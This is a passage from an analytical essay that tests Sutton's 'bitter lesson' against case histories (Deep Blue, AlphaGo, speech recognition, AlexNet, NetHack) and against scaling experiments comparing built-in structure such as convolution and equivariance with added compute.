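Brooks's best example is a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it, which a network trained for autonomous driving reads as a 45 mph speed limit. He says no person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. People also recognise a colour under very different lighting, an ability called colour constancy. The network hadn't learned this from tens of millions of training images. A developer could write a colour constancy stage by hand or assemble a much larger set of labelled images, but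 Brooks counts both as building knowledge in.

An engineer has to know how colour constancy works to write a stage for it, however, while a person only has to recognise a stop sign to label a picture of one. People can recognise faces, words and objects without being able to explain how, so labels can pass on abilities that nobody could write down as rules. This is largely what Sutton wants, since he objects to researchers building in their own theories of how thinking works. But labelling is still a human contribution, and it takes more labour as data sets grow. *The human knowledge loophole* agrees with Brooks on this point. Developers now select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks, and the post compares this to the older practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand.

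Brooks also wrote that most machine learning problems needed a specially designed network. This point was stronger in 2019 than it is now, when developers use variants of the transformer for text, images and sound. Designing these networks still takes a great deal of ingenuity, but much of that work carries over from one task to the next.

People learn from far fewer examples than machines do, and Brooks takes this as a sign that something is missing from current methods. *Headroom for AI development* puts the gap for language at about four orders of magnitude. The latest version of Microsoft's Phi models was trained on 10 trillion tokens, even though the developers tried to choose especially good text, so by this estimate a person learns from about a billion. The gap doesn't show what is missing. It could be built-in knowledge, and a reader who commented on Brooks's post pointed to the hundreds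 of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain. It could also be a learning method that needs fewer examples in every field, which would be the kind of general method that Sutton recommends.

Brooks proposes a different lesson, that researchers should consider everything a solution uses, including human effort, money and energy. He wrote that computing in a self-driving car took about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 watts for a human brain. Small robots can't carry that much power. Specialised chips use less, but engineers have to design them around a particular network, which takes human ingenuity. Sutton's essay is about which methods perform best, so he and Brooks could both be right. In the model with fast growth, the general system wins after 3.8 years, but by then its developer is paying about 70 times as much for training. A buyer who cares about cost per point might well prefer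 the system that scores lower.

### What counts as a general method

Sutton's account of computer vision leaves unclear what counts as built-in knowledge. He writes that modern networks perform better because they have discarded older hand-designed features and "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Brooks, however, cites convolution as evidence for the value of built-in knowledge.

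Convolution means applying the same small filter at every position in an image. Take a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 points and a layer with as many outputs. If every output connects to every input, the layer has 100 million weights. A convolutional layer can use a single 3-by-3 filter, which has 9 weights. This reduction relies on the assumptions that nearby points are related and that a pattern useful in one corner of an image is also useful in another. Brooks estimates that a network that had to learn these regularities for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. The assumptions don't always hold. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, gives the example of a QR code, in which knowing one point is little help in predicting its neighbours.

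Convolution is human knowledge about images, but it is also part of the method that won. Sutton's own advice makes convolution a harder case for his argument, because he lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, and treating an object the same way wherever it appears is a symmetry. His argument is easiest to defend if it is about how much knowledge is built in, since a convolutional network has much less than a program with hand-written detectors for edges and shapes. But amounts of built-in knowledge are hard to compare. Convolution, for example, combines two separate assumptions, and a network could have either without the other.

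The transformer is just as hard to classify. Its main mechanism, attention, computes how much each word in a passage should affect the network's interpretation of every other word. Hill (2024), in *Why transformers are obviously good models of language*, argues that this design closely matches certain linguistic theories. If he is right, the most successful general architecture has assumptions about language built into it.

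In a later essay, *The Bittersweet Lesson* (Hill, 2024), he suggests a way to tell useful structure from useless structure. Words that depend on each other are usually only one or two words apart. Transformers handle language better than recurrent networks, even though only recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, have a built-in preference for such short connections. Hill's explanation is that short connections are so common that any good learner will pick them up without help. The preference therefore adds little in ordinary sentences, and it gets in the way in the rare ones where related words are far apart. He concludes that if an expert can easily see a pattern in the data, a network can learn it, so designers should build in only what helps the network scale, learn or search. He thinks the transformer's design helps with all three. Attention helps it scale because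 it runs well on parallel hardware, and also lets it search over many interpretations of a sentence at once. Skip connections help it learn by letting the error signal reach the bottom layers of a deep network.

Hill's rule makes Sutton's advice more practical, but it also increases the danger of circular reasoning. A defender can explain any success afterwards by saying that the design helped with learning or search, and any failure by saying that it contained too much domain knowledge, so no result would count against the lesson. The lesson also has no deadline, so a defender can dismiss any lasting success of a knowledge-based method by saying that general methods will overtake it later.

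The choice of examples can also make the lesson circular. Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators. In factoring large whole numbers, better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than Moore's law. If these examples are excluded because AI problems are defined as the ones that hand-written methods handle badly, then the poor results of hand-written methods on AI problems follow from the definition.

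For a fair test, researchers would decide beforehand on a task, which parts of each system count as domain knowledge, a range of compute, and a date. They would then compare the systems at several levels of compute, with plenty of data for both. If the lesson holds, the advantage of built-in knowledge will shrink and then reverse. A lead that stayed the same or grew over a thousandfold increase in compute would count against the lesson, at least for that task. A comparison at only one level of compute would be very weak evidence, because in the model above the knowledge-based system also leads at first.

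*The human knowledge loophole* distinguishes two readings of Sutton's argument. The soft reading is that computation has historically beaten reliance on human knowledge, and the hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs. One new design that beats an old one with the same compute and data is enough to refute the hard reading. It doesn't refute the soft reading as long as the new design is itself a general method.

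### Domain knowledge and specialisation

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept the bitter lesson but reject a conclusion people sometimes draw from it, that one broad system will beat systems built for a single task. They separate domain knowledge, which is what developers know about a field, from domain specialisation, which is a system's concentration on one field. As methods scale, they expect developers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but they think such a system will still benefit from working only on proteins.

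A system can be narrow even if it has little built-in domain knowledge, or broad because it has a lot. AlphaZero was trained separately for each board game, so each version was a specialist, but its developers gave it only the rules and no human strategy. An assistant that answered questions on every subject from millions of hand-written facts would be very broad and full of domain knowledge. Sutton's argument favours AlphaZero over the assistant because it requires only the method to be general, not the resulting system.

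Goldfeder and colleagues base their case for specialisation partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem. This is a weak reason in practice, because the theorem covers every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern at all, whereas the tasks people care about have a lot of structure in common. Their argument from limited resources is better. A system with a fixed number of parameters and a fixed compute budget has less of both for learning about proteins if it must also learn to fold laundry, and training on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them. They acknowledge, however, that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure.

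Their main example, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, doesn't separate specialisation from domain knowledge. By their own account, it combined training on a single task with an architecture designed for that task, so either or both could explain its success. Researchers could test this by giving a generic architecture the same protein data and compute. If it did as well, AlphaFold's advantage would have come from concentrating on proteins. If it did worse and the gap stayed the same as compute grew, the knowledge in AlphaFold's design would be a counterexample to the bitter lesson.

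## What happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision

Sutton gives each of his four historical cases one paragraph and omits match scores, error rates and amounts of computation. The omitted figures support the general trend he describes in all four fields. But the winning systems contained more human knowledge than his summaries suggest, and in the speech competition he describes, the winner used less computation than any of its rivals.

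### Deep Blue

Chess programs still follow a design that Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program looks several moves ahead and uses an evaluation function to score each position it reaches, usually in hundredths of a pawn. It then works backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move. According to Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, early programmers tried to imitate human chess thinking, and the program Chess 4.5 first showed in the late 1970s that raw speed might work better. Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, became the first program of national master strength in the early 1980s. Deep Thought, for which Hsu designed the move generator, won a prize for grandmaster-level play in 1988.

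Chess programs that imitated people had fallen behind programs that relied on search long before IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The match doesn't measure how far behind they were, because Deep Blue played a person, not one of those programs.

Deep Blue combined 30 IBM workstations, each controlling 16 custom chess chips. Hsu gives its sustained speed as 200 million positions a second and estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions for each position, or about 8 × 10^12 instructions a second. In the three minutes usually allowed for a move, Deep Blue could examine nearly 40 billion positions, equivalent to about 1.4 × 10^15 instructions. A language model with 70 billion parameters needs about as many operations to write 10,000 tokens. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), in *Deep Blue*, give a lower average of 126 million positions a second for the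 longer searches in the match.

Deep Blue's speed had not been enough to win the first match, in 1996. It was level with Kasparov after four games, but he had found its weaknesses by then and won the last two. For the rematch, Hsu and his colleagues put chess knowledge ahead of speed when they designed the chip. They could have made the system two to four times faster with more software work, but used that time to improve its chess knowledge instead. According to the 2002 account, the evaluation function had about 8,000 features, up from about 6,400 in 1996. The team adjusted the weights of the positional features in software between games.

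Deep Blue won the rematch by 3½ to 2½. It had 480 chips by then, up from 216, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from speed and how much from knowledge. Sutton calls Deep Blue's method a simpler, search-based approach, which is fair compared with programs that imitated human thinking. But its designers chose more chess knowledge over more search when they had to pick one.

Better search algorithms contributed too. Alpha-beta pruning lets a program stop examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. If a move loses the queen to one reply, for example, the other replies don't matter. When the program tries good moves first, it can search about twice as deep in the same time. Hsu calculates that this could make a search of 40 billion positions up to 40 billion times faster. Alpha-beta pruning works in many other two-player games, so it fits Sutton's idea of a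 general method.

Quiescence search depends more on knowledge of chess. It continues a line of play past the normal depth until one side runs out of captures or declines to make any, so that the program doesn't count the pieces halfway through an exchange. This increases the number of positions searched two- to fourfold. In an early measurement that Hsu cites, it worked as well as searching two moves deeper for each side, which can require a thousand times as many positions. By that measurement, one piece of chess knowledge replaced a 250- to 500-fold increase in computation. That knowledge made search more effective, whereas Sutton assumes that built-in knowledge usually gets in the way of computation.

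### AlphaGo and its successors

A Go player has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 30 in chess, and counting stones is a poor guide to who is winning. Programmers spent decades writing rules about good shapes and safe groups of stones, but ordinary club players could still beat the programs. From 2006, programmers made rapid progress with Monte Carlo tree search. This method rates a move by playing many partly random games to the end, and concentrates on the moves that win most often. It needs little knowledge of Go beyond the rules, and within a few years it had brought Go programs to the level of strong amateurs.

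DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to this search. One network learned to suggest moves by studying about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and then improved through self-play. Another learned from self-play games to estimate who would win. DeepMind also gave the networks some hand-designed features, such as how many moves a group of stones was from capture. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by 4 games to 1.

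AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, started with random play and learned only from games against itself.

| Version | Learned from | Training compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Human games and self-play | About 2 × 10^21 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days of training | 4.9 million self-play games | About 10^22 | 100–0 against the 2016 version |
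| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days of training | 29 million self-play games | About 1.5 × 10^23 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger 2017 version |

The compute figures are rough. Epoch AI estimated the figure for the 2016 version, and the largest figure is based on OpenAI's finding that AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Compared with the longer run, the three-day run had about a sixth as many games and a network half as deep, so it took roughly a twelfth of the compute. By these estimates, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 with several times more training compute than its predecessor. During play, it used four of Google's AI chips instead of 48.

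AlphaGo's algorithms also improved, alongside the increase in compute and the removal of human examples. DeepMind found that a newer type of network raised AlphaGo's rating by about 600 Elo points, and that combining its two networks into one added about 600 more. Elo is a rating scale on which a 600-point advantage means an expected score of about 97%. Both gains were large, and neither required extra knowledge of Go.

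DeepMind also trained the same type of network on human games. This version always predicted professional players' moves better than the self-play version did, but its early lead in playing strength lasted less than a day. This is the closest thing to a controlled experiment in Sutton's four histories, and it fits his account of an early advantage that disappears. But the two versions differed in the amount of experience as well as its source, because self-play kept producing new games while the human collection stayed the same size.

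AlphaGo Zero still contained some human knowledge. DeepMind gave it the rules, the scoring system and the layout of the board, and used a convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption that local patterns matter. Because rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of a position, DeepMind also turned each position into eight training examples. Its successor, AlphaZero, didn't use these symmetries because chess doesn't have them, but it still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. With enough self-play, the built-in symmetries were unnecessary, as we would expect from Sutskever's remark about extra training data in disguise.

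Knowledge of Go still reduced the computation needed. In 2019, David Wu reported that his program KataGo learned through self-play with about a fiftieth of the compute comparable systems needed. Much of the reduction came from general improvements, but some came from techniques specific to Go. A developer with thirty graphics cards could therefore have good reason to build in knowledge that a company with thousands of chips would leave out.

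### Learned evaluation in chess

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its chess training took about nine hours on about 5,000 specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. Its score of 57% corresponds to an advantage of about 50 Elo points. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, though each AlphaZero evaluation took far more arithmetic.

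Stockfish's developers responded by replacing only part of their program. In 2020 they added a small neural network to evaluate positions, based on a design that Yu Nasu had created for shogi two years earlier. A chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can reuse most of its earlier calculation. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor inside a conventional search. The developers said that in games against the previous version, the new one would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. By early 2024 they had removed the hand-written evaluation.

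Learning thus replaced human chess knowledge, which fits the bitter lesson, but hand-written evaluation remained in the best conventional programs for more than twenty years after Deep Blue. That is much longer than the "slightly longer time than a typical research project" in Sutton's essay. Early versions of the network also learned from positions that Stockfish had scored with its own search and hand-written evaluation, so the network got some of its knowledge indirectly from the evaluation it would replace.

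The developers kept Stockfish's search, which includes many human-devised rules for deciding which moves to skip. They tune these rules by playing huge numbers of test games. Since 2020 Stockfish has usually finished ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open version of AlphaZero's approach, in the main computer championships. The leading chess program therefore combines learned evaluation with a search method that people have refined for decades.

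### Harpy, Hearsay-II and hidden Markov models

The speech competition in Sutton's essay was a five-year programme that the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, began in 1971. The goal was a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences. Dennis Klatt reviewed the results in 1977.

| System | Sentences misunderstood | Instructions per second of speech |
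|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 million |
| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 85 million |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 million |
| SDC's system | 76% | 92 million |

Harpy and Hearsay-II came from Carnegie Mellon University. Hearsay-II consisted of separate programs for different kinds of knowledge, such as syllables, words and grammar. Each program wrote its hypotheses to a shared memory, where the others could build on them. Harpy's developers compiled the vocabulary, pronunciations and grammar into one network of about 15,000 states. Every path through the network was a permitted sentence, and the program searched for the path that best fitted the sound. At each step it dropped all but the most promising paths, a technique called beam search.

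Harpy was the only system that clearly met the programme's goal, and it used about a third as much computation as Hearsay-II. Better-organised knowledge and a more efficient search explain its success better than brute force does. The comparison is rough, because Hearsay-II's test used 22 sentences from one speaker, while Harpy's used 184 from five. The two systems that performed worst also had harder grammars, which allowed many more words at each point in a sentence.

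Sutton describes the competition as one between knowledge-based entries and statistical methods based on hidden Markov models. Harpy was somewhere in between. Its developers took the single network from Dragon, James Baker's earlier system, which used a hidden Markov model. They left out Dragon's probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and wrote the grammar and pronunciations by hand. The main effort on statistical recognition was at IBM, outside the DARPA programme.

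A hidden Markov model treats speech as produced by a sequence of states that the listener can't observe directly. In a simple model of the word "yes", the states might be its three sounds. Every hundredth of a second, the model either stays in the current state or moves to the next one, and each state has its own probabilities of producing different measurements of sound. If the first state has a 20% chance of moving to the second at each step, the first sound will last five steps on average, but it can be longer or shorter, as it is when people speak slowly or quickly.

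To recognise a word, the program finds the word whose model would have been most likely to produce the recording. A model with 10 states has up to 10^100 possible paths through 100 steps, which is too many to try. Instead, an algorithm keeps only the best path into each state at each step, which takes at most about 10,000 comparisons. Training estimates the model's probabilities from recordings, so more speech and more computation can improve the model without anyone writing new rules about how sounds vary.

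Hidden Markov models became the standard method in speech recognition during the 1980s. In 1988 Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx recognised about 96% of words from speakers who were not in its training data, in a task with a 997-word vocabulary and a restrictive grammar. The method won, as Sutton says, but people still supplied the list of speech sounds and the dictionary that broke each word into those sounds.

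Deep learning first replaced one part of these speech recognition systems. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft used a deep neural network to estimate how well each sound fitted a hidden state, but kept the hidden Markov model. The word error rate on recorded telephone conversations fell by about a third, from 27.4% to 18.5%. The old and new systems learned from the same 309 hours of speech, so this result is better evidence than the 1976 results that a more powerful learning method helps.

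### AlexNet

The margin is clearest in vision. In the annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, programs had to sort images into 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per image, and it made an error if none was correct. The best programs in 2010 and 2011 made errors on 28.2% and 25.8% of images. They used hand-designed features, formulas that summarise such things as the directions of edges in each part of a picture. A learning algorithm then chose a category from these summaries.

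In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the ImageNet competition with AlexNet, a convolutional network that learned its features from the images. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry, which used hand-designed features. Entries with hand-designed features had improved little since 2011, but three years of results are too few to prove that the approach had levelled off.

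The winning figure came from a combination of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger ImageNet collection of about 15 million images. A combination of five networks that used only the contest's 1.2 million training images had an error rate of 16.4%. Even a single network had an error rate of about 18%, so the extra data and the combination of networks explain little of the margin.

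Training AlexNet took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP by OpenAI's estimates. The rival teams published no comparable total, so the ratio of AlexNet's compute to theirs is unknown. Any well-equipped laboratory could have obtained this much computing power, but the other teams had no method that could use it as well. Convolutional networks dated from the 1980s, but making them work at this scale required faster hardware and several improvements in training methods.

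Besides using convolution, Krizhevsky and his colleagues built in a few assumptions through the training data, for example by adding mirror images of the photographs. AlexNet also depended on human labels for more than a million images. The ImageNet team paid tens of thousands of people over the internet to label them, and Brooks says this kind of labour should be counted.

### The NetHack Challenge

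NetHack is a text-based computer game in which the player must explore more than 50 dungeon levels, find an amulet and return to the surface. The game creates a new dungeon each time, and a player who dies has to start over. In 2021 researchers held a competition at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, to compare learned agents directly with hand-written programs. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports the results.

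The organisers offered $20,000 in prizes, with separate tracks for agents that used neural networks and agents that didn't. They changed the starting character from game to game, so an agent couldn't specialise in the easiest one. The 483 registered entrants made 631 submissions, and the organisers tested the finalists' agents on 4,096 games each. No agent won a game, so the ranking depended on the median score.

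Hand-written programs took the top three places. The best of them, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the winner in the neural track. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the lead over neural approaches at more than fourfold. Even RAPH, the winner of the neural track, was a hybrid whose developers wrote the rules for exploring, eating and managing equipment by hand and trained a network only for fighting.

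AutoAscend divided NetHack into strategies, such as exploration, combat and emergency healing, with rules for when one should interrupt another. In a fight, it scored 34 possible actions with a hand-written formula and chose the best. It ate fresh, safe corpses first, then stored rations when hungry. It prayed when fainting from hunger, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer. A person can write the prayer rule in one line, but a learning agent has to discover it by starving in many games and happening to pray at the right moment, and the benefit to its score may come thousands of steps later.

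Hambro and colleagues say finding such strategies, and working out which early action caused a much later result, were still open problems for reinforcement learning. They also say it was unclear how to give a learning agent the knowledge in NetHack's online guides. The programmers who wrote programs by hand could read the guides and turn them into code.

The learned agents probably used very little compute. One baseline that many teams built on could reach a mean score of about 700 in less than a day on a single graphics card. At the card's top speed, that is at most about 10^18 FLOP, or less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute for AlphaGo Zero's longer run. Some teams may have trained for much longer, but the contest compared the two approaches with little compute, where Sutton would expect built-in knowledge to win.

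Piterbarg and colleagues then tested whether more scale would close the gap. They recorded AutoAscend's games, along with the strategy it was using at each moment, and trained neural agents to imitate it. With a better network and a hierarchy of strategies, their agent beat earlier fully neural ones by 127% in median score when it learned only from recordings, and by 25% when it could also practise. They concluded that scaling alone was not enough to match the best hand-written programs. This is stronger evidence against the lesson than the contest, though it covers only the methods and the range of scale they tried.

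### NetHack with language models

Unlike the agents of 2021, language models have been trained on a lot of text about NetHack, but they still play it badly without help. Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, tested 14 models on the game with either single game commands or a library of 78 hand-written skills. Each skill is a small program for a task such as exploring a level or fighting a monster, and the model chooses which one to run.

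The researchers measured progress with a score from BALROG, a set of game tests for language models. The score is the estimated chance that a human player who had reached the same dungeon level and experience level would go on to win. The models averaged 0.69% with single commands and 1.98% with the skills. The skills also reduced the cost of a game by 86%. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, was still far from winning, although it reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with the skills, compared with 3% without them.

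In the clearest case Cupiał and colleagues found, the larger model gained more from the skills, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the advantage of built-in knowledge shrank with scale. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters got 1.7 times as deep into the dungeon with the skills as without them, and a 70-billion-parameter version got 3 times as deep. Even the larger model is small by current standards, so the trend could still reverse at larger scales.

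They also trained two smaller models on the game by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Actions | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Single commands | 22 | 203 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Skills | 178 | 550 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | Single commands | 36 | 335 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | Skills | 216 | 675 |

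Training widened the gap in points between agents with and without the skills, from 156 to 347 for Llama and from 180 to 340 for Qwen. But the ratio between their scores fell from about 8 to 2.7 for Llama and from about 6 to 2 for Qwen. A supporter of the lesson could cite the falling ratio, while an opponent could cite the wider gap. The comparison also somewhat favours the skills, because the researchers gave each agent the same number of decisions and a single skill can carry out many game commands.

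A more general kind of help has produced better results. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, gave language models a log of everything they had seen and done, and let them search it with code. The log contains no rules or advice about NetHack. With GPT-5.6, the best game scored 25.7% on the BALROG measure. The best game on the public leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, scored 20.6%. The best game by Glyphbox, a system with tools designed for NetHack, scored 12.6%, but it used an older model, GPT-5.2.

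The log helped most when an agent played several games in a row. Over five games, the agents' best results averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. The highest result was 40.8%. However, Fox and colleagues used the same random seed for all five games, so an agent might have learned about its particular dungeon as well as about NetHack.

It is unclear whether learned agents have overtaken AutoAscend. The 2021 contest's results can't be compared directly with BALROG's, because the contest reported game scores and BALROG reports a percentage based on the levels an agent reaches. The skills experiment also reported scores, but the contest used a harder version of the game with changing characters. General systems have improved a great deal at NetHack in the five years since the contest, but hand-written skills still help the models in the direct comparison, and none of the agents in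 these studies has come close to winning reliably.

### What case histories can show

Sutton introduces his four cases as "some of the most prominent" examples of researchers learning the lesson late, so they were bound to support it. Someone looking for famous successes could have found four even if general methods had won in only a tenth of all fields. To estimate how often general methods win, researchers would have to list fields before knowing the outcomes and include those where knowledge-based methods are still ahead.

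Failures of general methods are also harder to find, because people seldom write histories of programs that didn't work. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw developed the General Problem Solver, which used one search method for many kinds of problem. It could solve simple puzzles but not difficult practical problems, and many researchers turned to systems with more specialised knowledge. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned by self-play to play backgammon almost as well as the best people, but a similar attempt in chess, Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess, lost most of its games against a conventional program. In 1995 these failures would have looked like evidence against general methods. A supporter of the lesson can now reply that the methods only needed more computation, which AlphaZero's later success in chess makes plausible.

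The four cases are also not fully independent. AlphaGo used convolutional networks taken from computer vision, and deep learning transformed speech recognition and vision at about the same time, using the same kind of graphics cards. If something unusual about neural networks or the hardware of that period explains one success, it may explain the others too.

Chess and Go also suit general methods especially well. A program can play as many games as its hardware allows, the rules determine exactly who won, and the program can try a move in its search and take it back. NetHack also provides unlimited games, but a player can't take back a move or see the rest of the dungeon, and there is no equally strong opponent to make the task harder as the agent improves. Its score is also an unreliable measure of skill. Hambro and colleagues found that some agents stayed on the upper levels, where weak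 characters are safer, and that some ended games once they reached a certain score, to save time. Some expert players try to win with as few points as possible. Unlimited data was therefore not enough for learned agents to win in 2021.

Despite these limits, the four histories show that decades of expert knowledge do not give a system a permanent lead. General methods can take a long time to overtake that knowledge, and the winning systems often keep some of it. The effect of compute is hard to isolate because several things usually changed at once. Deep Blue's team improved both speed and knowledge between matches, and AlexNet changed the features, the training methods and the hardware together. DeepMind's comparison of training on human games with training through self-play is more informative because the type of network stayed the same.

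## Experiments that compare built-in structure with scale

Some experiments test the bitter lesson more directly than these histories do. Researchers vary how much structure they build into a network, train each version with different amounts of data or compute, and check whether the structure helps less as those amounts grow.

Several of these studies describe their results with a power law:

L = F / C^γ

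L is the error on examples the network has not seen, C is the training compute, and F and γ are numbers fitted to the measurements. Built-in structure can lower F, which divides the error by the same factor at every compute budget, or raise γ, which gives an advantage that grows with compute. In Sutton's argument, structure reduces the error at first but makes it fall more slowly as compute increases.

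### Image recognition

In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google dropped most of the assumptions about images that are built into convolutional networks. Their Vision Transformer cuts an image into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and treats them like words in a sentence. Every square can affect every other from the first layer, and the network has to learn which squares are neighbours.

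Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained the transformer on collections of 1.3 million, 14 million and 303 million labelled images. Convolutional networks did better with the smallest collection, but the transformer did better with the largest. Trained on the largest collection, it reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for a large convolutional network from the same company, and took about a quarter as much chip time to train.

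The three collections differed in content as well as size, so the team also trained networks on random samples of the largest one. With 9 million images, a transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used similar compute, but with 90 million or more it did better. The team also tried hybrids, which put a transformer on top of convolutional layers. These were slightly better than pure transformers when little compute was used, but the difference disappeared in larger models. Walton and his co-authors later used the same idea for small datasets by putting a convolutional stage at the input of a compact transformer.

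The 2020 results fit the bitter lesson well, but they don't prove that convolution holds a network back at large scale. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained modern convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images. The largest compute budget was about 275 times the smallest, and error fell as a power law as compute increased across that range. After further training on ImageNet, the best network reached 90.4% accuracy, about the same as vision transformers with similar budgets.

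Smith and colleagues compared their convolutional networks with published results for transformers instead of training both, so small differences mean little. The convolutional networks' performance showed no sign of levelling off. With enough images, it seems to matter little whether a network starts with convolution's assumptions or learns what it needs from the data. Some of the transformer's lead in 2020 probably came from its training methods and the amount of compute rather than from the absence of convolution.

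### Equivariance

Physical symmetries test built-in structure more strictly than convolution does, because they hold exactly. Rotating a molecule by 90 degrees leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms by 90 degrees too. The design of an equivariant network guarantees that its predictions behave this way for every rotation. An ordinary network has to learn this behavior from examples, and usually learns it only approximately. Developers can help with data augmentation, which here means rotating the training molecules at random and rotating the correct forces to match.

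In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one that was otherwise as similar as possible. They simulated scenes in which three to ten solid objects fell and collided. Each network received the objects' positions at two moments and predicted their positions at the next.

To test data efficiency, the team fixed compute at 10^18 FLOP and varied the number of unique training tokens from 2 million to 200 billion. The equivariant transformer did better, and its lead was largest when data were scarce. But with data augmentation, the ordinary transformer did just as well on little data, provided it went through the examples thousands of times.

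Augmentation could not close the gap in compute efficiency, however, because it makes no difference when a network sees each example only once. With practically unlimited data and budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP, the equivariant transformer had about half the error of the ordinary one at every budget. The ordinary transformer's error scaled with compute to the power of −0.268, so it would need 2^(1/0.268), or about 13 times as much compute, to halve its error and match the equivariant one.

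The equivariant transformer performed better at the budgets tested, but it did not improve faster with more compute. Its exponent was 0.236, slightly lower than the other model's, and the confidence intervals overlap. If extrapolated, the two fitted lines would cross at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred million times the largest budget in the experiment, but the uncertainty is large enough that they might never cross.

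The 13-fold saving may be much smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, partly because their software for the equivariant network used the chips less efficiently. That network also performed about 61 operations per parameter for each training token, compared with the usual 6, so the 6ND rule would badly underestimate its training compute. The ordinary transformer also had some human knowledge built in. Both networks ignored the order in which the parts of a scene were listed and had to move each object as a rigid whole, a rule that substantially improved results in early trials.

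Training on augmented data does not always replace a built-in symmetry. In *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026), an ordinary network trained on augmented data never reached the target accuracy when the symmetry included more than three rotations, while an equivariant network, which has the symmetry built in, did. The ordinary network exactly matched the equivariant one when it also averaged its predictions over all the rotated versions of each test example. The equivariant network does this averaging internally, so part of its advantage came from extra computation when making predictions.

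Tests with images have been much smaller. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) covers models with at most half a million parameters and leaves open whether its results hold at scale. It suggests they might because larger sets of symmetries leave fewer connections to calculate, though this saving was not visible in models this small.

### Forces between atoms

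The most active debate about equivariance is in chemistry and materials science. Researchers there train networks called machine-learned interatomic potentials to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, as a substitute for quantum-mechanical calculations that take more computation. *Open Molecules 2025*, a collection of about 100 million calculated examples, allows researchers to test these networks at larger scales.

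The best evidence for a steeper slope comes from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025). They trained four kinds of message-passing network, in which each atom repeatedly exchanges information with its neighbours, on up to 34 million examples from this collection. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents.

| Network | Built-in treatment of rotation | Exponent γ | Increase in compute that halves the error |
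|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | None | 0.142 | 132-fold |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 55-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 15-fold |
| eSEN | More detailed directional quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 5.6-fold |

The networks with more elaborate symmetry improved faster as training compute grew, and the rates of improvement ranked in the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of operations. By their fitted formulas, eSEN has a higher error than GemNet-OC at 10^15 FLOP but a lower error above about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. In Sutton's argument, the more general method overtakes with more compute, but here the network with more elaborate symmetry does.

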